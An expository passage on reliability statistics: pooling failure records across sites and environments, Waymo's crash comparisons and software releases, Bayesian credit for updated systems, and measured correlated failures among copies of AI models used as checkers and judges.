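The first term in the brackets is the variance due to chance, which shrinks as the site's hours grow. If σ² is zero, the weights are proportional to hours, and the result is the ordinary pooled rate. If σ² is large, every site has nearly the same weight, however long it has run. With the variance found in the four-site example, a site with a million hours would have only about 1.2 times the weight of a site with 100,000, so one very large installation would not dominate the combined rate.

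All four sites in the example have the same exposure, so the OREDA estimate of the mean is again 2 per 100,000 hours. The standard deviation between sites is 3.1, larger than the mean. The OREDA handbook prints a 90% range next to each mean, and a gamma distribution would give a range of 0.003 to 8.1 here. A calculation that uses only the mean leaves out this variation between sites, which is the most informative part of the entry.

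The Nordic T-Book, which covers nuclear plants in Sweden and Finland, and the German database ZEDB both use two-stage Bayesian methods. In the first stage, the analyst starts with a prior distribution for the parameters that describe variation between plants and updates it with the records of every plant except the one of interest. This produces a distribution for the failure rate at a plant about which nothing else is known. In the second stage, the analyst uses that distribution as the prior for the plant of interest and updates it with the plant's own record. Each plant's record is used in only one stage, so no failures are counted twice.

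The analyst still has to choose the shape of the distribution of failure rates across plants. A gamma distribution with α below 1 allows many plants to have rates very close to zero, while a lognormal distribution, a common alternative, does not, so the two can give different estimates for a plant with no recorded failures. Kurt Pörn, who developed the T-Book's method, mixed a gamma distribution with a second, much vaguer component so that the estimate for an unusual plant would not be pulled too strongly towards the rest. The prior for the distribution's parameters also matters, and longer records do not remove its influence. Even if engineers knew the exact failure rates of ten plants, they would need data from more plants to determine how much rates vary in general.

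### Clean records from other environments

Empirical Bayes and the OREDA estimator can measure how much sites vary only if there have been failures. When no site has had a failure, the observed spread is zero, and OREDA uses the rate for a broader class of equipment instead. This is often the case for critical software, where a supplier has long failure-free records from a few sites and a customer wants to use the software at a new one.

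*Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products* (Littlewood and Wright, 1996) analyses this case in terms of pairs, each made up of one product and one environment. The same program in two factories counts as two pairs, and so do two programs in one factory. Each pair has its own probability of failure on demand, p. The assessor is "indifferent" between the pairs beforehand, which is the paper's term for treating them as exchangeable. *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence for the Quantitative Assessment* (Littlewood and Wright, 1995) had applied the same mathematics to different products from one developer.

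The model has the structure of a two-stage Bayesian method. The values of p come from a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. The assessor doesn't know *a* and *b*, and treats all values within some region as equally likely. Littlewood and Wright suppose that there have been 10 million demands without a failure in each of three environments, and calculate the chance of 10 million without a failure in a fourth. They repeat this for 12 starting beliefs, and the table shows four of them.

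| Belief before any data | No data | Three other clean records | Own clean record only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague (*a* between 0 and 1, *b* between 1 and 2) | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Average p at most one in 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Average p at most one in 100,000 | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Variation between environments known almost exactly | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

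In the first row, 30 million failure-free demands elsewhere give a 75% chance of success in the new environment, while 10 million in the environment itself give 96%. Littlewood and Wright conclude that experience elsewhere improves confidence only modestly. That is a fair summary for a site that already has a long record, though even there the other records cut the chance of a failure in the next 10 million demands from 4% to 1%, at almost no cost. For a site with no record, they raise the chance of success from 6% to 75%, which is a large improvement but still far below what a safety-critical system needs.

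### Where the 0.75 comes from

The figure of 0.75 appears in all eight rows where the assessor has a vague belief of this kind, even though the chance of survival before any data varies from 3% to 10%. Littlewood and Wright conjecture that if k − 1 environments have each survived X demands, the chance that the next one does so tends to (k − 1)/k as X grows. With three earlier environments, k is 4 and the limit is 0.75.

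A short calculation supports the conjecture for these priors. The parameter *a* controls how strongly the values of p pile up near zero, and a smaller *a* means more environments in which the software almost never fails. For small *a* and large X, the chance that a randomly chosen environment survives X demands is close to X^(−a), and the chance that k of them do is X^(−ka). If all values of *a* from 0 to 1 are equally likely, averaging over them gives

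∫₀¹ X^(−ka) da ≈ 1/(k ln X)

The chance that the last environment survives, given that the others did, is this average for k environments divided by the average for k − 1:

[1/(k ln X)] / [1/((k − 1) ln X)] = (k − 1)/k

The number of demands cancels, so in the limit only the number of environments matters. Reaching 90% takes nine earlier environments, and reaching 99% takes 99.

By the same approximation, if three environments had each survived a billion demands, the chance that a fourth survives 10 million would be about 0.79. If ten environments had each survived 10 million, the chance for a new one would be 0.91, with only a thirtieth of the total demands. Littlewood and Wright note that suppliers usually have a lot of data from a few environments, which is the less useful kind of record.

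An environment's own record counts for more because the vague prior spreads p over many orders of magnitude. Software that has survived 10 million demands in one environment probably has a p far below one in 10 million there, so it is unlikely to fail in the next 10 million. The approximation gives a chance of surviving them of ln(10⁷)/ln(2 × 10⁷), or 0.96, which agrees with the table. This figure also depends on the prior. If all values of p from 0 to 1 were equally likely beforehand, software that had survived 10 million demands would have only a 50% chance of surviving another 10 million.

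When the total number of demands is fixed, the benefit of spreading them over more environments depends on the size of that total and the assessor's prior beliefs. In a simpler version of the model, the software is either perfect in a given environment or fails there once in 100,000 demands, and the assessor doesn't know in what share of environments it is perfect. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, a million failure-free demands in one environment raise the chance of perfection in a new one from 50% to 67%, while half a million in each of two raise it to 75%. But an assessor who initially puts the chance of perfection at around 10% may do better to concentrate a small number of demands in one environment. With one such prior, this holds for totals below about 380,000, because splitting them would leave each record too short to distinguish perfect software from faulty software.

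### How far the limit depends on the prior

The limit of (k − 1)/k holds when the assessor gives values of *a* near zero the same prior weight as slightly larger ones. If the prior density near zero is instead proportional to *a*, which makes near-perfect families of environments less plausible, the limit is the square of (k − 1)/k, or 0.56 for three earlier environments. If the density is proportional to 1/√a, which favours such families, the limit is the square root, or 0.87. If the assessor rules out all values of *a* below some positive number, the chance of survival eventually falls to zero as X grows, however many environments have clean records.

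Two rows of the table give answers above 0.75, but the clean records barely affect them. An assessor who is certain at the start that the average p is at most one in 100,000 already gives the new environment a 96.9% chance, and the three records raise this to 97.0%. In the last row the records do not change the answer, because an assessor who already knows how environments vary learns nothing from seeing three more. A supplier who quotes 97% on this basis should justify the starting belief to the customer. Littlewood and Wright call some of these priors unreasonable because they assume so much before any evidence.

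A supplier might have such an argument, based on failure data from several hundred earlier sites, which would show how much environments vary, or on a formal proof that covers most of the code. This evidence must be separate from the clean records under discussion, or those records would be counted twice.

The other defensible way to reach a higher figure is to show that the new environment has the same p as the earlier ones. If all four environments had the same p, their demands would form a single record, and the 30 million clean demands would count directly as evidence about the next 10 million. With the vague belief from the first row, the chance of success would then be about 98% instead of 75%. An engineer could support the claim of equal p by showing that the new site uses the same settings and equipment and sends the same kinds of input in the same proportions. Littlewood and Wright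 advise suspicion of any appeal to "similarity" that supports stronger claims than their model allows. Two factories in the same industry with the same pumps are similar in the everyday sense, but that justifies only indifference between them, which leads to 75%. The higher figure requires evidence that the differences between the factories don't affect whether the software fails.

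## Driverless fleets: pooling across cities and software releases

In a robotaxi fleet, thousands of cars run the same driving program, which the company changes often. The cars work in cities with different streets, weather and traffic, so a single crash rate for the fleet pools data from different cities and software releases. The most detailed public record comes from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project.

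### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety website, Waymo compares the cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It plots 95% confidence intervals without printing their values, but readers can recalculate them from the crash counts that the published percentages imply.

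| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These intervals assume that crashes are independent and that the human rates are exact. Chance errors in those rates hardly matter, because people drive billions of miles in these cities. A systematic error would matter more. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The other two rows are not corrected for underreporting.

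Waymo also gives separate results for each city. The rates below are injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

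In each of the five cities, the reduction in injury crashes is too large to be chance, so the overall reduction does not come from only some of them. There is much less evidence on serious injuries. Atlanta has had no serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two there, so their absence is weak evidence of a reduction.

The pooled reduction of 82% depends on where the cars drive. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the crashes expected from human drivers, so it has a large influence on the pooled figure. If Waymo drove its next 100 million miles in a city just like Los Angeles, the pooled reduction would fall to 79%, even though the cars would be driving no worse.

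### Freeways and software releases

Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because its cars have driven too few miles on them. Including freeways could lower the fleet's crash rate while shrinking its apparent advantage over human drivers. A hypothetical fleet might have 0.7 injury crashes per million miles on city streets, where people have 3.8, and 0.3 on freeways, where people have 0.5. If it moved half its driving from city streets to freeways, its overall rate would fall from 0.7 to 0.5, but its advantage would shrink from 82% to 77%. Readers could not tell from either average that its advantage on freeways is only 40%.

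The comparison does not separate software releases either. Waymo explains that splitting the miles would make each estimate less certain, and that researchers who study features such as automatic emergency braking routinely group several manufacturers' systems together. It also points out that the total is weighted toward recent miles. More than a third of the 271 million miles date from the first half of 2026.

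Pooling releases is reasonable for Waymo's purpose, which is to measure how its cars have affected road safety so far. But a passenger getting into a car today depends on the current release. Waymo says it approves each new release through a separate process of tests and acceptance criteria.

### Outside checks and objections

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

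The results by city vary more. Police-reportable crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. San Francisco's 35% is compatible with the 90% in the table above because the two figures cover different kinds of crash and different years. A city's ranking can therefore depend on which crashes the analyst counts.

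The IIHS researchers also criticised the federal data because companies must report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but can't show whether any fleet crashes less often. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) calls the IIHS team's own method of reading every report "unsustainable" as fleets grow.

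Waymo has answered several other objections, some more convincingly than others:

- Some of its cars drive empty, so there are fewer people on board to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer.
- The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study with the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo with newer cars over 25 million miles and found 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. That deals with old cars, though Waymo had only 11 claims in all. There is no comparison with sober drivers because nobody records how far they drive.
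- The cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, a limit that analysts raised in Quartz (2026). Waymo uses human crash data from the same areas, which makes the comparison fairer but does not extend it to other roads.
- Crash data miss dangerous driving that ends without a collision, as Ahmed Banafa of San Jose State University argues in a news report carried by Webull. More miles of the same data would not answer this.

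Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated in *Driving to Safety* how many miles that might take. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3.0 divided by that rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover that distance.

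At the end of June 2026, Waymo was 3.7 million miles short of that figure, or about a week's driving at its recent pace. Passing it does not complete the demonstration, because one death in the record raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes one unchanging program, and the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

### Predicting a new city

Waymo's comparison covers five cities, but by August 2026 the company was deploying cars in 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). An insurer has to set a price in a new city before the cars have any record there.

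Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, tested how well crash records from some cities predict crashes in a new one. The data were 648 Waymo crashes of all severities in four cities, over an estimated 116 million miles. Rates ranged from 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. A single pooled rate predicted poorly, especially for Phoenix. The other three cities had 514 crashes in 69.4 million miles. At that rate, Phoenix would have had 345 crashes, but it had 134.

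Partial pooling, which lets cities differ, predicted the missing city much better but left wide uncertainty about new cities. For Miami, Jang's 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles. Giving more weight to cities with similar streets and traffic might narrow the interval, but Jang's simulations suggest that it would take data from about 12 cities to show whether this helps.

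Jang also tried to separate three software versions and estimated a far higher crash rate for the most common one. This estimate is hard to trust because Waymo publishes miles by city but not by release, so a version with more crashes may have driven more miles.

### A fault in every car

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis, almost its whole US fleet, because of a software fault. Its cars had driven into closed freeway work zones at least 13 times, six times in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May, according to federal filings described in ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Waymo immediately restricted freeway driving but kept its cars running on other streets. It had issued another recall earlier that year over flooded roads.

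A fleet can have a low average crash rate even if every car shares a fault, as long as the fault is rarely triggered. Even if all 13 entries had injured someone and Waymo had included them in its comparison, the reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. In fact, the comparison excludes freeways, and crash data do not include entries that end without a collision anyway.

This fault should be measured per closed work zone that the cars approached, not per mile driven. Driving into 13 zones is a failure rate of 13% if the cars approached 100 of them but 0.13% if they approached 10,000, and we can't work out from Waymo's mileage how many they approached.

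Each car met a closure on its own route, so the cars did not all fail at once, unlike the about 100 that did in Wuhan. Flooding is more likely to make many cars fail together, since one storm can flood many streets in the same hour. A year of driving in dry weather would provide no evidence about such failures, however many cars took part.

The fault was also easier to deal with because all the cars ran the same program. Thirteen incidents in two cities were enough to justify restricting thousands of cars, most of which had never driven into a closed work zone. The same mistake by 13 human drivers would have been little evidence of what the next driver would do. But because the cars shared a program, the whole fleet lost access to some freeways at once.

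### Starting again from zero

The filings listed a repair as "under development" in June. A repair creates a new release, and someone then has to decide how much the earlier miles count as evidence about it. IEC 61508 accepts operating experience only from an identical system under identical conditions, as Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. They find this too strict because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability, so the old record is still relevant, though less so than before.

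How much evidence is lost by counting each release separately depends on the claim. If Waymo installed a new release on every car every four weeks, each release would drive about 15 million miles at the fleet's recent pace of about half a million miles a day. At the current average rate, it would have ten injury crashes, compared with 57 for human drivers over the same distance. That would be enough to show a reduction of between 67% and 92%, so Waymo could now publish useful injury figures for each release, though it once drove too few miles to do so.

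Fifteen million miles is far too few for judging rarer outcomes. If a release had no serious-injury crashes in that distance, its record would barely show that it was better than human drivers. If it had no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be 20 per 100 million miles, about 18 times the US average that RAND used.

### Credit for a system that is probably no worse

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, look for a middle course between counting all the old experience and counting none. They consider a new system that does the same job as the old one in the same environment. The assessor must justify a confidence c that the new system's probability of failure is no higher than the old one's:

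P(p_new ≤ p_old) = c

This is a claim about everything the system does. Removing a known fault supports the claim but does not prove it, because the repair may introduce another fault. Better development methods also support it, but a good process sometimes produces a poor program.

The assessor also needs a belief about the old system. Suppose its probability of failure is known to be exactly one in 1,000, and c is 90%. Nothing in these beliefs says how bad the new system might be in the remaining 10% of cases. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore assumes the worst, which is that the new system would then fail every time. The expected probability of failure is

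0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

or about 100 times that of the old system. The old record earns almost no credit until the new system has passed some tests of its own.

A few successful tests rule out the worst cases. In another example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and c is again 90%. The worst-case expectation falls to 5.1 in 1,000 after ten successful runs and to 1.04 in 1,000 after 1,000. However many runs succeed, it never falls below one in 1,000, because "no worse" allows the new system to be only as good as the old one. To get a lower figure, the assessor needs reason to believe that the old system may have been much better than one in 1,000.

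A complete prior distribution for the old system can supply that reason. In one example, an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse can claim an expected failure probability of 26 in a million after 100,000 successful runs. The standard calculation at 99% confidence, which gives no credit for the old system, needs 175,000 runs for the same figure. If the assessor is only 90% confident that the new system is no worse (c = 90%), the expected failure probability after 100,000 runs is 114 in a million, which the standard calculation reaches after about 40,000. The comparison is rough because it sets an expected value against a confidence bound. Still, the old record saves a lot of testing only if the assessor is nearly certain that the change did no harm.

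### Why the old record can be too optimistic

Littlewood and colleagues prove that it can be too optimistic to take the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one and then add the new test results, even when the assessor is certain that the update did no harm. The method looks cautious because the new system may well be better.

For example, suppose the old program's failure rate was equally likely to be one in 1,000 runs or one in a million. If the new program has the same two possible rates and passes 10,000 runs, the tests practically rule out one in 1,000, and its expected failure probability is about one in a million.

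But suppose the update would have improved the bad program to one failure in 10,000 runs and left the good one unchanged. The new program is then certainly no worse than the old one, but the improved bad program fails so rarely that it has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 runs. If the new program passes, there is still a 27% chance that it is the improved bad one, and its expected failure probability is about 28 in a million.

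### Carrying a record to another city

The same mathematics applies when the program stays the same but its environment changes. Salako and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that has driven in one city without a fatal crash and is about to start in another. The company wants 95% confidence that the rate in the new city is at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles. It is 90% confident that the car meets a stricter goal of one per 10 billion miles in each city.

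Without the first city's record, the company would need 75.5 million miles without a fatal crash in the new city. If it is also 95% confident that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, their formula gives these requirements:

| Miles without a fatal crash in the first city | Miles needed in the new city |
|---|---|
| None | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
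| 10 billion | 112 million |

A good record in the first city initially reduces the requirement, but beyond about 460 million miles, more success there increases it. The beliefs leave a 5% chance that the car does worse in the new city, and they don't rule out that it does badly there while being almost perfect in the first. Ten billion clean miles in the first city make it more plausible that the car is almost perfect there, which the worst-case prior links with poor performance in the new city. This result is a reason not to rely on a long record elsewhere when the assessor can't say why the two cities should be alike.

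Confidence that a change does no harm therefore has to come from evidence about changes, such as the operator's history of updates. If the last 50 updates had done no harm and the next was of the same kind, the chance that it would make the cars worse would be below about 6% at 95% confidence. That supports a c of about 94%. But to count those 50 updates as harmless, the operator would have needed enough miles on each release to notice a deterioration.

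## Whether runs of one AI model fail independently

Waymo's cars run one program on many roads, and a company that sells access to an AI model runs that model on many customers' tasks. Each new task starts another run, often alongside thousands of others. An accounting firm might use such a model to read 10,000 invoices in a night and find no mistakes in its work. Whether that counts as 10,000 independent runs depends on what the runs have in common and how alike the invoices are.

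### What changes from run to run

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

Even then, two runs may differ. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) attributes this to how commercial services round the model's numbers, process requests in batches and spread them over many machines. Runs on different tasks also have different prompts, context (the documents and earlier messages the model reads) and results from tools such as web search.

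Every run of a model uses the same weights, the numbers set during training. It also has the same gaps in knowledge and bad habits from training, often called blind spots. Many copies share standing instructions and tools as well.

Chance alone changes the outcome more on some tasks than on others. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes two runs of an agent calling the same tools in the same order but filling in different values. *ContractBench* (2026) ran each of its tasks three times at temperature 0. Eight tasks produced most of the variation, and the other 25 came out essentially the same every time.

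Results can vary more between runs on harder tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 107 operations research tasks, three times each. The model succeeded at least once on 47 tasks but all three times on only 14, so on 33 tasks the result depended on the run. The results were still far from independent. The counts imply that a single run succeeded between 23% and 34% of the time. If all tasks had been equally hard and the runs independent, the model would have failed all three times on 31 to 48 tasks and succeeded all three times on at most about four. It actually failed all three times on 60 tasks and succeeded all three times on 14.

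### The same task and different tasks

Copies of an AI model can fail independently in one sense but not in another. Someone using a second copy to check the first needs to know whether both fail on the same task, while someone adding up a record needs to know whether a failure on one task makes failure on another more likely.

Let pₜ be the chance that the model fails on task t, and p the average of pₜ over all tasks. If two copies receive the same task and sample separately, both fail with probability pₜ². Averaged over tasks, this equals p² plus the variance of pₜ, so the correlation between two copies on the same task is

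r = (variance of pₜ) / [p(1 − p)]

If two copies each receive their own task, drawn separately at random, both fail with probability p × p. This probability has no variance term, so for a fixed p the runs are independent, however large r is.

A record of single runs can support a claim about a model's failure rate, but it doesn't show whether a second copy would catch the first one's mistakes. For example, one model might always fail on a tenth of tasks and never on the rest, while another has a 10% chance of failing on every task. A second copy of the first model always repeats the original result, so r is 1 and using a second copy as a check is useless. A second copy of the other model would get nine in ten of the failed tasks right, and r is 0. But if each model runs once on each of 10,000 separately drawn tasks, both records contain 10,000 independent runs with a 10% failure rate, and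 nobody could tell them apart.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured these two kinds of dependence separately in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They gave 15 models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and collected 2.51 million answers. They split each answer's error, measured in powers of ten, into the model's average error on that question and a remainder specific to the run. The remainders of two copies had correlations between −0.01 and 0.03, so on any given question the copies behaved as independent draws. But all copies of a model shared its average error on each question, and that average differed greatly from question to question, so the total errors of two copies answering the same question had a correlation of 0.906 across all the questions.

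Averaging the answers of 30 copies therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. It would have fallen by 74% to 79% if the copies had also been right on average about each question. Letting the copies debate for three rounds removed 93% of their disagreement but left their shared error unchanged, so agreement after a debate was not evidence that the answer was right.

### Two instances on 18,000 missions

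*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured joint failure in a setting closer to office work. A program generated 18,000 short retail and finance missions, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. One agent handled each mission and passed its output to another, and fixed code, not an AI judge, decided whether each agent had broken a rule. The researchers registered their hypotheses and sample sizes in advance.

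The first agent always ran on mistral-small-24b. The second ran on the same model in 6,000 missions, on a smaller model from the same vendor in another 6,000, and on a different vendor's model in the rest.

| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both, if independent | Both fail, when either does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
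| Same vendor (ministral-8b) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
| Different vendor (gemma-3-12b) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.5% |

With two instances of one model, at least one failed on 2,418 missions and both failed on 2,177 of them. The correlation was 0.92.

The last column misleadingly favours the model from the same vendor over the one from a different vendor, because ministral-8b is a weaker model that failed alone on 757 missions, and each of those lowers the percentage. The odds ratio, which compares the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed with the odds when it has not, does not depend on the agents' failure rates in this way. It was about 780 for the same model, 130 for the same vendor and 107 for the different vendor. Changing the model lowered it significantly here and in two other arrangements of agents. Changing the vendor as well made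 no consistent difference, contrary to one of the registered hypotheses. The experiment tested only one substitute of each kind, so it provides little evidence about vendors in general.

Running the second agent on a different model helped less in practice than one might expect from the odds ratios. When the first agent failed, the second also failed 92% of the time if it ran on the same model and 87% of the time if it ran on gemma-3-12b.

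Some of this joint failure may come from the handoff, since an agent that receives a wrong result has a harder job. In a further experiment, three agents attempted the same mission without seeing each other's work. When at least one of two agents running on the same model failed a mission, both failed it 83% to 85% of the time, so the handoff clearly doesn't explain most of the 90%.

In the same data, one mission's outcome revealed little about the next. Correlations between successive missions were at most 0.055 in absolute value, and the largest design effect was 1.15, so one agent's 6,000 missions gave at least as much information as 5,200 independent runs. Adding the second instance's runs on the same missions doubled the number of runs but increased the information by only about 4%, because the two instances' outcomes had a correlation of 0.92. The low correlation between missions is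 expected, because a program drew the missions at random, which customers do not do.

### Three copies with the same wrong idea

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested more capable models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The test used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Each simulated player followed one of two conventions about what a hint means. The models read transcripts of the opening rounds of 250 games and had to work out which convention each player used.

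For the four Claude models, three copies were all wrong about a player 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the ratio was 3.5. These ratios depend partly on accuracy, so the joint failure rates are easier to compare. If copies always shared their errors, the ratio would be 9 for a model that was wrong a third of the time and 25 for one that was wrong a fifth of the time. The table covers only players who had received a hint, and so had given some evidence of their convention.

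| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three, if independent | Three copies are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |

The last column shows how many equally accurate, independent readers would all be wrong as often as the three copies were. From the top row to the bottom, a single copy's error rate falls by almost two-thirds, but the rate at which all three copies are wrong falls by less than half. Better models had mostly eliminated the errors that varied from one run to the next. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, three other copies all did the same 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini.

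About a quarter of the players had received no hint, so the models could only guess. Most copies guessed "A", the convention that the prompt listed first. Independent coin tosses would have been no more accurate, but three of them would rarely have been wrong together. Making Opus 5.5 reason for longer used 13 times as many tokens but did not make it more accurate about players with hints, and three copies were still equivalent to only 1.10 readers.

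### Why a hundred reviewers can amount to two opinions

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) show in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that adding more copies of a model to check another copy's work soon stops helping if the copies share errors. By the formula for the effective sample size, n reviewers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 2n/(n + 1) independent ones. This gives 1.5 for three reviewers, 1.8 for ten and 1.98 for a hundred, and the figure stays below 2 however many are added.

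Averaging cancels only the mistakes that differ between reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, at least half the variance of a single reviewer remains however many reviewers are averaged, which is the variance two independent reviewers would leave. At a correlation of 0.92, as in the mission experiment, the limit is equivalent to 1.09 independent reviewers.

Counting many copies as two independent opinions can still overstate the chance that at least one of them notices a fault. Suppose a shared blind spot makes every copy miss the same 5.3% of faults, and each copy independently misses 5% of the rest. Each copy then misses about 10% of all faults, and the correlation between copies is about 0.5. Two copies both miss 5.5% of faults, and a thousand copies all miss 5.3%. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% would both miss only 1%.

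Ghanem and Al-Bander assume values for the correlation rather than measuring it. A value of 0.5 is lower than those measured for copies of one model in the estimation and mission experiments, so if anything it understates the correlation.

### Panels of different models

Mixing models helps, but less than the number of models suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item in total. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation experiment, answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for copies of one model. At those correlations, thirty different models would be equivalent to 1.65 independent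 ones, and thirty copies of one model to 1.10. Mixing models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6%, but no mixture did significantly better than the best model alone.

Some figures of this kind measure agreement between models rather than shared failure. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.52 among five models, equivalent to 1.6 independent evaluations. That calculation uses the models' answers, not their errors, so five perfect models would count as one because they would always agree.

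Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied the beta factor, the share of failures that come from a common cause, to a system in which three models vote. The models read pages from the European Chemicals Agency and extract the official hazard codes for a substance. The calculation takes the failure probability of the best model, assigns a share of it to causes that make all three models fail, and treats the remaining failures as independent. It also adds a small term for failures of the voting software.

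Raising the shared part from zero to 100% moved the upper estimate of the system's failure probability only from 6.2% to 7.2%. Shared causes may matter more than this small increase suggests. The best model, GPT-5-mini, did not fail in any of its 90 runs, so even a large share of its failure probability is small. The calculation also treats any failures shared by only the two weaker models as coincidences.

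The same formula gives a very different result for three copies of one model. If each copy fails on 10% of tasks and the voting software is perfect, majority voting reduces failures to 2.8% when none of the failures have a shared cause, 5.8% when half do and 9.0% when nine-tenths do. Tunctürk and colleagues tried a range of shares because they had no measurement of the true one. The beta-factor model gives a share of about 95% for the two instances in the mission experiment, though that figure includes any effect of the handoff.

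### Hard tasks or shared blind spots

Copies may fail together because some tasks are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, long before language models, in which 27 programs written separately to one specification failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People also make mistakes together. In records of people labelling pictures, Beaumaster and Schrater found that three people were all wrong about a picture 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Among people who judged emotions in video clips or forecast world events, the figure was 2.7 times.

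To separate the two explanations, Beaumaster and Schrater fitted a statistical model in which only the difficulty of each player and the accuracy of each AI model affect the chance of an error. Difficulty alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate, so it accounts for most of the excess. But copies of the three most accurate Claude models were all wrong more often than difficulty predicted, 1.66 times as often for Opus 5.5. This additional excess disappeared in teams that mixed Claude models. The mixed teams' rate of joint failure about players with hints was 7.5%, compared with 9.0% for copies of Opus 5.5, even though the mixed teams were less accurate on average.

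The remedy for identical wrong answers depends on their cause. A different model can cover one model's blind spot, but a task that is hard for every model requires better evidence, or leaving the decision to someone who has that evidence. The mission experiment is less clear about the cause, because its substitute models differed from the original in ability as well as in training. Most of the joint failure remained after the substitution, which fits task difficulty as the larger cause.

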